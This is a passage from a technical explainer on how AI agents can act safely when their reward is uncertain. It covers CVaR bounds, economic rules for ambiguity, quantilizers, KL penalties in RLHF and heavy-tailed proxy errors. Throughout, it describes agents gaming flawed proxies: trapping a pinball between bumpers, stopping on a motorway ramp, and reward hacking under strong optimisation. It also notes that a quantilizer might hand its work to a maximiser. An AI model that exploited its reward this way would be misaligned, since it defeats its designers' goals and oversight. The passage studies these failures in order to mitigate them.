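| *Breakout* | Trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| *Seaquest* | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
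| *Seaquest* | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The method worked well in *Beam Rider*, where the mean favoured the idle agent but the 5th percentile revealed it as a poor one. In *Breakout* the 5th percentile correctly ranked the idle agent below the partly trained one, but it rated the best agent as by far the riskiest. No recording had scored more than 32 points, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings did not rule out that players should hit only the lower layers of bricks. In *Seaquest* the idle agent had by far the highest 5th percentile despite scoring nothing.

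Adding one or two recordings fixed both failures. In *Seaquest*, the researchers added one ranked recording of the idle agent, and that agent's 5th percentile fell to −578.2. In *Breakout*, they added one recording of the idle agent and one of the best agent, and the best agent's 5th percentile rose to 289.1. But they knew which agents to record because they could see the true scores.

### When the guarantee fails

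All of these bounds are relative to the posterior. If the true reward has a probability of at least τ, the true score can't be lower than the CVaR, because the worst τ of the posterior is at least as bad as a tail made up entirely of the true reward. If its probability p is smaller than τ, other candidates fill the rest of the tail and can hide a disaster. When no candidate gives the option more than M points, the true score can fall below the CVaR by as much as

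(τ/p − 1)(M − CVaR).

With τ = 5%, p = 1%, M = 10 and a CVaR of 5, the true score could be −15, which is 20 points below the CVaR.

If C had a probability of one in a million, the clutter robot would clear everything at a tail share of 5%, with a CVaR of almost exactly 8. CVaR therefore gives almost no protection if someone has badly underestimated the probability of C.

A smaller tail share does not help if realisability fails and the true reward has no probability. Brown and Niekum's grid-world tests could not reveal this problem because they drew the true rewards from the same family as the candidates. They found that the bound often underestimated the loss when demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time and c was set to 50, which overstated their reliability. Values of c up to 10 worked well, but a designer would have to know roughly how reliable the demonstrators were to choose c.

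The Atari bounds also depend on good features, accurate rankings and adequate sampling, as their designers acknowledge. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* states that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

Optimisation can also exploit errors in the posterior. In another *Beam Rider* test, researchers compared an agent trained on the true game score with one trained on the most likely reward from Bayesian REX. Over the first 2,000 steps, the true-score agent scored 2,135.2 and the Bayesian REX agent only 649.4. But the posterior's 5th percentile was 19.5 for the true-score agent and 38.1 for the Bayesian REX agent, so a designer who trusted the bound would have picked the worse agent. That agent was trained on a reward from the same posterior used to judge it.

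## Rules for ambiguity from economics

A robot that plans for the worst fraction of a reward posterior still relies on the posterior's probabilities. Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the decision maker doesn't trust any single probability distribution, and they have proposed many rules for choosing under it. The soft minimum and CVaR can both be written as such rules.

### Ellsberg's urns

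In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet names one or more colours and pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has one of those colours.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

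*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the experiments that followed. People typically prefer a bet on "red" to a bet on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, because yellow is in both bets, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

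People probably make these choices because they prefer known chances. Red's chance of winning is known to be 1/3, while black's could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The chance for "black or yellow" is known to be 2/3, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

Ellsberg's other example has two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black, and one with red and black in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the 50–50 urn. If their choices were based on probabilities, each colour in the unknown urn would need a probability below one half.

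These choices violate the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage had made part of the standard theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect which one we prefer. "Red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that payment to $100 in both bets produces the other pair of bets, but people's preference reverses.

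### Four rules that fit the common choices

**Maxmin expected utility** scores each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions and chooses the option with the highest score. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed which axioms lead to this rule. Under the standard independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, should not change which we prefer. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this only when the third option pays the same in every state. They add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options likes a coin toss between them at least as much. For example, if the urn might contain no black balls or no yellow ones, a bet on either colour has a score of 0, but a coin toss between the two bets wins with probability 1/3 whatever the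 urn contains.

With candidate rewards, the set contains probability distributions over the candidates. The rule becomes the worst-case rule if the set includes every possible distribution, and the ordinary average if it includes only one. Suppose the designers of the clutter robot trust only that C's probability is between 5% and 30%, and that A is twice as probable as B. The lowest average reward is 0.53 for clearing everything, 3.97 for clearing only the familiar items, and 2 for sweeping, so the robot clears only the familiar items.

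Ellsberg suggested mixing a best estimate with a minimum, with weights that reflect a person's confidence in the estimate. BROIL, which mixes the average with CVaR, has the same form.

**Alpha-maxmin** scores each option as α times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its highest. If we allow every distribution over the candidates, the clutter robot clears only the familiar items when α is between 1/6 and 2/3. α alone does not measure caution. An agent with α = 2/3 that knows nothing about the black and yellow balls makes the same choices as an agent with α = 1 that gives each of those colours a probability of at least 2/9. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that nobody had yet found a general set of axioms for the rule.

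**Smooth ambiguity aversion**, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, assigns a probability to each possible distribution. It computes an option's expected utility under each distribution, applies a curve φ that penalises low values, and averages the results using the assigned probabilities. It drops the usual assumption that people merge the probabilities of the distributions with those within them. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility. The rule can be hard to test because people's choices alone generally do not reveal φ and the probabilities assigned to the distributions.

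**Multiplier preferences**, from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, start from one reference distribution p. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any other distribution q, but incurs a penalty that grows as q moves away from p. A parameter θ scales the penalty.

The table compares the rules on Ellsberg's bets. Each figure is the known chance of winning that would be as good as the bet under that rule. The figures for the average and the last two rules are based on an urn that is equally likely to contain 60 black balls or 60 yellow ones.

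| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Smooth, φ a square root | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Multiplier, θ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

All four fit the common choices. The maxmin rule with the widest set is rather crude, since it rates "red or yellow" no higher than "red" alone.

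### The soft minimum and CVaR as worst cases

The multiplier rule, applied to candidate rewards, is the soft minimum with β = 1/θ. In symbols,

soft minimum = minimum over q of E_q[R] + (1/β) KL(q, p),

where E_q[R] is the option's average score under q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q, p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

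To derive this, let S = Σ pᵢ exp(−βRᵢ), so that the soft minimum is −(1/β) log S. Define a distribution q* by qᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−βRᵢ)/S. Taking logarithms gives log(qᵢ/qᵢ*) = log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + βRᵢ + log S. If we average this over q, divide by β and rearrange, we get

E_q[R] + (1/β) KL(q, p) = −(1/β) log S + (1/β) KL(q, q*).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when q = q*. The minimum is therefore −(1/β) log S, and q* is the opponent's best choice.

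With β = 0.1, when the clutter robot considers clearing everything, the opponent raises the probability of C from 10% to 68%. This lowers the average score from 6.4 to −10.5, and adding the opponent's penalty of 9.6 gives the soft minimum of −0.9. When the robot considers clearing only the familiar items, the opponent raises C's probability to just 16%, because C's score for that option is not much lower than the other extensions' scores.

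CVaR has a similar formula:

CVaR = minimum over q of E_q[R], where every qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/τ.

With a tail share τ of 20%, the opponent can multiply any candidate's probability by up to five. To minimise the average, it gives the lowest-scoring candidate as much weight as it can, then moves to the next lowest, until the weights add up to 1. The result is the average over the worst 20%. For clearing everything, C gets its maximum of 0.5 and B gets the remaining 0.5, so the CVaR is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 8 = −6, as before. CVaR is a case of maxmin expected utility in which the set of distributions is those the opponent can choose.

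The two formulas show why the rules treat an unlikely disaster so differently. If C has a probability of one in a million, a CVaR opponent with τ = 5% can raise it only to 20 in a million. Under the soft minimum with β = 1, making C almost certain incurs a penalty of about 13.8 points, which the opponent accepts because the change lowers the score by nearly 30.

Doubling every score changes the soft minimum's choices but not CVaR's. The distributions that CVaR allows do not depend on the scores, whereas the soft minimum's penalty is a number of points, which becomes smaller relative to the scores when they double. Both rules still have the zero-point problem.

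### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, which does deal with the zero-point problem. An option's regret under a candidate is how far it scores below the best option under that candidate. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. In the clutter example, the best scores under A, B and C are 10, 8 and 2.

| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
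|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Clear familiar items only | 4 | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Sweep only | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The robot clears only the familiar items. Adding a constant to all of C's scores does not change this, much as in inverse reward design when the reference score covers all available routes.

The choice still depends on the units, but in this example it is fairly stable. If we multiply C's scores by anything between about 0.18 and 4, the robot still clears the familiar items. With a smaller multiplier it clears everything, and with a larger one it sweeps. Like the worst-case rule, minimax regret does not use the candidates' probabilities.

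The main drawback of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the robot could also pack the unfamiliar objects carefully into crates, which scores −5 under A, −4 under B and 12 under C. The best score under C is now 12, so the largest regret is 12 for clearing the familiar items, 10 for sweeping and 15 for using the crates. The robot switches to sweeping, although it never uses the crates. A robot that maximises the average or minimum score would not switch.

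Minimax regret also does not explain Ellsberg's choices. If black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, both bets in each pair have a largest expected regret of 1/3, so the rule ranks them equally.

### When the uncertainty is about values

In Ellsberg's urn, the uncertainty is about a fact, and one utility function scores every result, so $100 is worth the same whichever ball comes out. With candidate rewards, the scoring itself differs between candidates. A robot that compares −20 under C with 10 under A assumes that a point means the same under both, and the axioms behind the economists' rules provide no way to check that assumption.

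Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral uncertainty, when a person unsure which moral theory is right needs to weigh a loss under one theory against a gain under another. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord later argued for giving every theory the same variance instead. For the clutter robot, Lockhart's proposal would scale every candidate so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

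| Option | A | B | C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0.90** | 0 |
| Clear familiar items only | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.64 | **0.60** |
| Sweep only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |

The worst-case rule now leads to the sensible choice, but averaging now leads to a more reckless one, because rescaling removes the information that C's loss is large. Even if we replaced C's −20 with −2,000, its rescaled score would still be 0 and an averaging robot would still clear everything. The scale also depends on which options are available, since adding one very bad option would push the other options' scores closer together.

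Candidate rewards have one advantage over moral theories in that they all fit the same training evidence. Suppose every candidate ranks a room cleared of familiar clutter above the same room left alone. We could set those two outcomes to 1 and 0 under every candidate, which would fix both the unit and the zero point. But if tidying hardly matters under one candidate compared with everything else, that candidate's other scores will be enormous and may dominate the choice.

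### Plans that change when information arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that when information arrives partway through a decision, ambiguity-averse agents make choices that most economists would consider absurd. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives several examples, which can also be set up with Ellsberg's urn.

Suppose a win is worth 10 points and the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. The agent wins if it is, and otherwise bets on red or black. Before learning the answer, a maxmin agent plans to bet on black, because that plan wins on black or yellow and guarantees an average of 6.67 points. The plan to bet on red wins on red or yellow and guarantees only 3.33. But once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1 and that of black is between 0 and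 2/3, so it now prefers red.

There are three ways to handle this reversal, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to all of them:

- **Ignore it.** The agent may pay a small fee to keep both bets open, intending to choose black, and then choose red. It ends up with a bet it could have had for free.
- **Foresee it.** The agent would give up as much as 3.33 points to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.
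- **Stick to the plan.** Suppose the prize for yellow costs 3 points in advance. The agent pays and later bets on black, for a guaranteed average of 3.67. If the prize cost 4 points, the agent would not pay, and would later bet on red. The final bet is the same in both cases, except for money it has already spent or saved.

A robot that maximises CVaR has the same problem. Suppose the clutter robot uses a tail share of 20%, and a human offers to tell it whether B is the right reward. If the answer is yes, the robot clears everything. If the answer is no, the probability of C rises from 10% to 14.3%, so C makes up more of the tail and the robot sweeps.

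| Situation | What the robot does | CVaR before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Clears familiar items | 2.5 |
| Answer, and the robot keeps to its best plan | Clears everything if B, familiar items otherwise | 3.0 |
| Answer, and the robot reconsiders | Clears everything if B, sweeps otherwise | 2.0 |

If the robot knows it will reconsider, it prefers not to hear the answer.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this is a reasonable trade-off. Information never harms an agent that can commit to a plan, and in the table it raises the CVaR by 0.5. Being unable to commit then lowers the CVaR by 1, which is more than the information added. The title refers to three things a theory cannot fully combine: complete freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans the agent will want to carry out. Siniscalchi agrees that ignoring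 the reversal is irrational, but considers the choice among the remaining approaches a matter of taste.

Other economists have tried to remove the reversal. Epstein and Schneider restrict the set of distributions so that plans and later choices agree. Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how the agent updates. In the example with the 3-point prize, their agent discards every distribution that gives black a probability below 1/6, which makes betting on black acceptable after the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent then forms different beliefs from the same evidence, and Siniscalchi shares some of their concerns. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, another reply, argues that many of the criticisms do not apply to several newer models.

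Whether an agent with several candidate rewards reverses its plan after learning more depends on the rule it uses and the kind of information it receives. The worst-case rule, the soft minimum and minimax regret cause no reversal when an answer only rules out some candidates. Such an answer divides the candidates into two groups, those ruled out and those that remain. The lowest score overall is the lower of the two groups' lowest scores, and the largest regret overall is the larger of their largest regrets. The soft minimum adds a separate term for each candidate. The best choice for one group therefore does not depend on the other.

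Unreliable hints are harder to handle. Suppose option A scores 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, option B scores the reverse, and a safe option scores 4 under both. Following a hint that is right 90% of the time gives an average of 9 under either candidate, so a robot that maximises its worst-case score plans to follow it. But when the hint arrives, both candidates are still possible, so A and B could each score 0, and the robot takes the safe 4 instead.

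Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a sensible suspicion of unknown odds. In everyday life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds, but nobody can rig the urn in the experiment after seeing the bet. On this view, worst-case planning is sensible only against an opponent. A learned reward may be an intermediate case, since an agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the reward's errors even if nobody planted them.

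### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends the maxmin rule to agents that learn about their environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the environment. Its guarantees usually require one of those descriptions to be true, a condition called realisability.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a stream is 0 and leave the others open. The agent treats the hypothesis as a set of environments and plans for the worst of them. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's expected score is at least as high as in this worst case, even without a complete model of the environment.

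The theory avoids reversals by carrying forward the value the agent would have received in situations that did not occur. Its updates, like Hanany and Klibanoff's, therefore depend on more than what can still happen.

This relaxes the realisability assumption for facts, but the basic theory takes the reward as given. An agent with the wrong reward would therefore pursue it just as robustly. A similar approach to values could specify the reward only in part. For the clutter robot, familiar items might have known scores, while each unfamiliar object could be worth anything within some range. The designers would still have to choose a range wide enough to include each object's true value.

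### A worst case over levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use minimax regret, to counter goal misgeneralisation. In their method, an adversary chooses the training levels. They take the worst case over levels rather than rewards, and score the agent in every level with a single reward that they assume is correct.

The paper's main theorem bounds regret under ideal training. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. It therefore loses at most ε after deployment, however the mix of levels changes, as long as every new level is one the adversary could have chosen.

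An adversary that minimised the agent's score would be less useful than one that maximised its regret, because it could keep choosing mazes with no solution. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, since no policy could do better, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing one.

The researchers tested the method in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Mice trained on random levels learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. All the regret-based methods worked when that share was only 1%. The most advanced adversary could edit levels and had access to the best achievable score in each. It worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

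Without such exact knowledge, the adversary has to estimate regret, for instance by subtracting the agent's current score in a level from its highest score so far in that level. This failed in a maze where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training had mostly involved few keys and many chests, and the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret in those levels, which were the ones that mattered, and the level-editing method did worse than training on random levels.

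The main obstacle to using this method when several candidate rewards remain is that it assumes the reward is correct in every level. A designer who never thought about cheese outside the corner may have written a reward that is wrong there, and the adversary would then train the agent thoroughly on the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in such rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

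## Quantilizers, which limit optimisation without listing rewards

A quantilizer limits the damage from a mistaken reward without a list of alternative rewards. It follows a single proxy score but samples its action from a distribution the designers already trust. Jessica Taylor described the idea in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market, which might crash the market because avoiding a crash isn't part of its goal.

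A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. The designers choose a base distribution D over actions or whole plans. D(a) might be the probability that a careful human would take action a.
2. The agent ranks the actions by their proxy score U(a).
3. It keeps the highest-scoring actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only the part that fits.
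4. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept.

With q = 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that D ever takes. The agent can approximate q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 actions from D and picking one of the best 100 at random.

An agent that accepts any plan above a fixed standard is less predictable than a quantilizer. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe such an agent in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It needs a plan with a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the standard. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose the same plan if people almost never do such things.

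### Bounding the cost

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For an action it keeps in full, Q(a) = D(a)/q. For the action at the cut-off, Q(a) may be lower, and for the rest it is zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, a type of action with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at most 1 in 100 under the quantilizer.

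This proof applies to any cost, so it covers broken vases, market crashes and harms nobody has thought of, as long as they are rare or small under D. The worst-case clutter robot would sweep dust over delicate instruments, because none of its candidates covered that harm. If careful cleaners would sweep such a room only once in 1,000 visits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would sweep it at most once in 100.

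Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how this relates to the worst-case rule. He splits the true reward into the proxy U and a hidden part I, and assumes that I averages at least −k under D. In other words, designers may forget to mention a danger, but their own behaviour mostly avoids it. If the hidden part can never be positive, a quantilizer guarantees a true score of at least

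(average proxy score under Q) − k/q.

No strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the right q. It thus applies the worst-case rule to an infinite set of candidate rewards, namely every reward that never exceeds the proxy and is at most k below it on average under D.

To prove optimality, suppose a strategy takes some action a with probability above D(a)/q. Let the cost of that action be 1/D(a) and the cost of every other action be zero. The expected cost is then 1 under the base distribution but more than 1/q under the strategy, which breaks the bound. Any strategy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Within those limits, a strategy gets the highest proxy score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

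A quantilizer reweights actions to raise the average score, while CVaR's imaginary opponent reweights candidate rewards to lower it, subject to the same kind of limit.

The guarantee also depends on randomness, which Demski recommended as a defence against adversarial Goodhart. An agent that always takes the same action may have picked the one with all the hidden harm. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the same framework, points out that a bonus for actions likely under D does not solve this, because the agent still tends to settle on a single action.

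### Quantilizing on several candidates

The proxy score can be an average or a minimum over candidate rewards. Suppose a careful cleaner in the original clutter room would clear everything 1% of the time, clear only the familiar items 70%, sweep 25% and do nothing 4%. The table shows how often a quantilizing robot would choose each option.

| Score and q | Clear everything | Clear familiar items only | Sweep only | Do nothing |
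|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, q = 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Average, q = 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Average, q = 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum, q = 0.5 | 0 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Minimum, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A robot that maximised the average would always clear everything. A quantilizing robot with q = 0.5 does so only 2% of the time, because careful cleaners rarely do. When a robot quantilizes on the minimum, the minimum protects against harms that at least one candidate penalises, and the base distribution protects against unlisted harms that people seldom cause.

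### Choosing q

Suppose 90% of the actions under D are ordinary, with proxy and true scores of 1. Another 9.9% are clever and score 5 on both. The remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw in the proxy, so their proxy score is 10 but their true score is −100.

| q | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 3.95 |
| 0.01 | 5.50 | −5.50 |
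| 0.001 | 10.00 | −100.00 |

As q falls, the proxy score keeps rising, even after the true score has collapsed. *Embedded Agency* describes this danger, in which turning a knob seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

A designer who knew k could calculate the best q. Here the exploits fall short of their proxy score by 110 points, so k, the average hidden cost under D, is 0.11. The guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, at 5.05 − 1.1 = 3.95. But if the designer knew only that k was at most 0.5, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be just 0.05, while plain imitation would guarantee about 0.9.

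Designers rarely know k, which supports Armstrong's complaint that quantilizers are hard to calibrate. He also doubts that they are always conservative, and the last two rows of the table support that doubt. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilization to agents that may receive a false reward signal. It took the threshold as given and left open when an agent could adapt it.

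### Choosing the base distribution

Taylor and colleagues consider the base distribution the main problem. Random actions from it must be safe, and those from its top 1% must also be likely to solve the task. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion, and the bound then allows expected harm up to a billion times that of the base distribution.

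Human behaviour can also have large hidden costs that are cancelled out by equally large hidden benefits. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. In the example above, suppose every action in the top 10% is 10.1 points worse than its proxy score, and every other action is 1 point better. The average hidden cost under D would be only 0.11, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would incur the hidden costs without the benefits and get a true score of −5.05.

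Carey extended the theory to cover such cases. If hidden benefits are limited, quantilizing still has the best guarantee, though a weaker one. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or plain optimisation has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this last case realistic for a fully general autonomous system, whose actions could have enormous effects, good or bad. It leaves open whether quantilizers suit important narrower tasks.

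A quantilizer might also hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom do this if people would almost never do it. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. Its base distribution would have to make unsafe redesigns rare.

### Many choices in a row

The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each choice separately. Quantilizing one choice can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/q, so over T choices the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1 and six choices, that factor is a million.

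Suppose an agent picks two whole numbers from 1 to 10 and wants a high total. The base distribution is uniform, so each of the 100 pairs has a probability of 1%. If the agent quantilizes each pick separately with q = 0.1, it always picks 10 and 10, which makes that pair 100 times as likely. If it quantilizes the pair as a whole with the same q, it samples from the ten pairs that total 17 or more and picks 10 and 10 a tenth of the time, which is ten times as often as under the base distribution.

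Choosing a whole plan at once therefore keeps the factor at 1/q, but the agent has to search a far larger set of options. Separate choices are safe enough if their harms simply add up, because the total is then still at most 1/q times the base total. They are dangerous when harm comes from a combination of ordinary choices, such as the individual letters typed to write a harmful computer program.

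Carey tested quantilizers on three game tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In a hopping task, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the optimiser fell over. In video pinball, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations and beat the optimisers on all three tasks.

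Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving and pinball. This does not match the theory, which provides a guarantee only for pinball. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, and each result came from five runs.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

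RLHF usually penalises moving away from the original model with a KL divergence. Training maximises the average learned reward U minus η KL(π, π₀), where π is the new policy, π₀ is the original model and η sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each response a a probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(U(a)/η). The soft minimum uses the same exponential weighting, except that its opponent gives extra weight to low scores instead of high ones.

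A quantilizer depends only on the ranking of the scores, whereas a policy with a KL penalty also depends on their size. In the three-part example, a policy with a KL penalty and η = 2 takes exploits 5% of the time. If the exploits' proxy score rises from 10 to 20, it takes them 89% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes them 1% of the time in both cases.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), or 2.3 for q = 0.1. But a policy with a small divergence may far exceed the quantilizer's bound on expected cost. If it raises the probability of some action from one in a billion to 1%, its divergence is only 0.15, but that action contributes ten million times more to the expected cost.

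Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how this can make the KL penalty useless. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 has a chance of one in a billion. A policy that raises that chance to 1% adds at least about 10 points to the average proxy score, with a divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003. A policy that targets large enough errors can get this gain with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the errors are independent of the true value, the true value hardly changes. If the errors were light-tailed, with a chance of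 e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

"Catastrophic" here means that the agent gets a huge proxy score but no more true value than the original model, though not necessarily less. Kwa and colleagues add that training may not find such a policy, because it is not the only good solution to the penalised problem.

They also analyse an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is nearly a quantilizer. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen actions returns to its original level if the proxy's errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are independent and sufficiently light-tailed. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore also erase the gains of a quantilizer with a very small q, although one with q = 0.1 could never raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action above one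 in 100 million.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value, V. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The most extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre actions with large errors, so the average true value falls back towards 0.

Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in their experiments. One reward model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs that the reward model would score unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, for a divergence of 13.35. But they tested only two small or medium-sized models from before mid-2024, and could not search all possible responses. They suspect that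 RLHF still goes wrong when the reward is optimised too much because error and true value are dependent.

Designers can also limit the reward itself. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) capped the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) while a model was writing. Without a cap, stronger optimisation raised the reward, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as a rival's fell below 40%. With a tight cap, this reward hacking did not occur. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can cause its own errors. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

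### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different measure of divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, and measure a new policy's departure from the base by the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 under the new policy. Here μ and μ₀ are the frequencies with which the new and base policies take action a in state s. Their theorem is

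true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy.

The standardised proxy is the sum of r times the standardised true reward and √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated remainder. A policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √χ², so any proxy gain beyond √(1 − r²)·√χ² must come from the true reward.

For a single choice, a quantilizer's χ² is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and r = 0.9. The top 10% of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.5. The top 1% average 2.67, but the deduction is 4.34, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

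The chi-squared divergence is also large for the policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to 1%. It is about 100,000, whereas the KL divergence was 0.15.

Comparing how often two policies reach each situation also helps when harm builds up over many steps. In one driving example, the agent hacks its proxy by stopping indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp. Braking there for a second is normal, but human drivers hardly ever stay stopped there. A penalty on each action could miss this, but comparing how often each policy is stationary on the ramp would show a large difference.

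### Choosing the best of several samples

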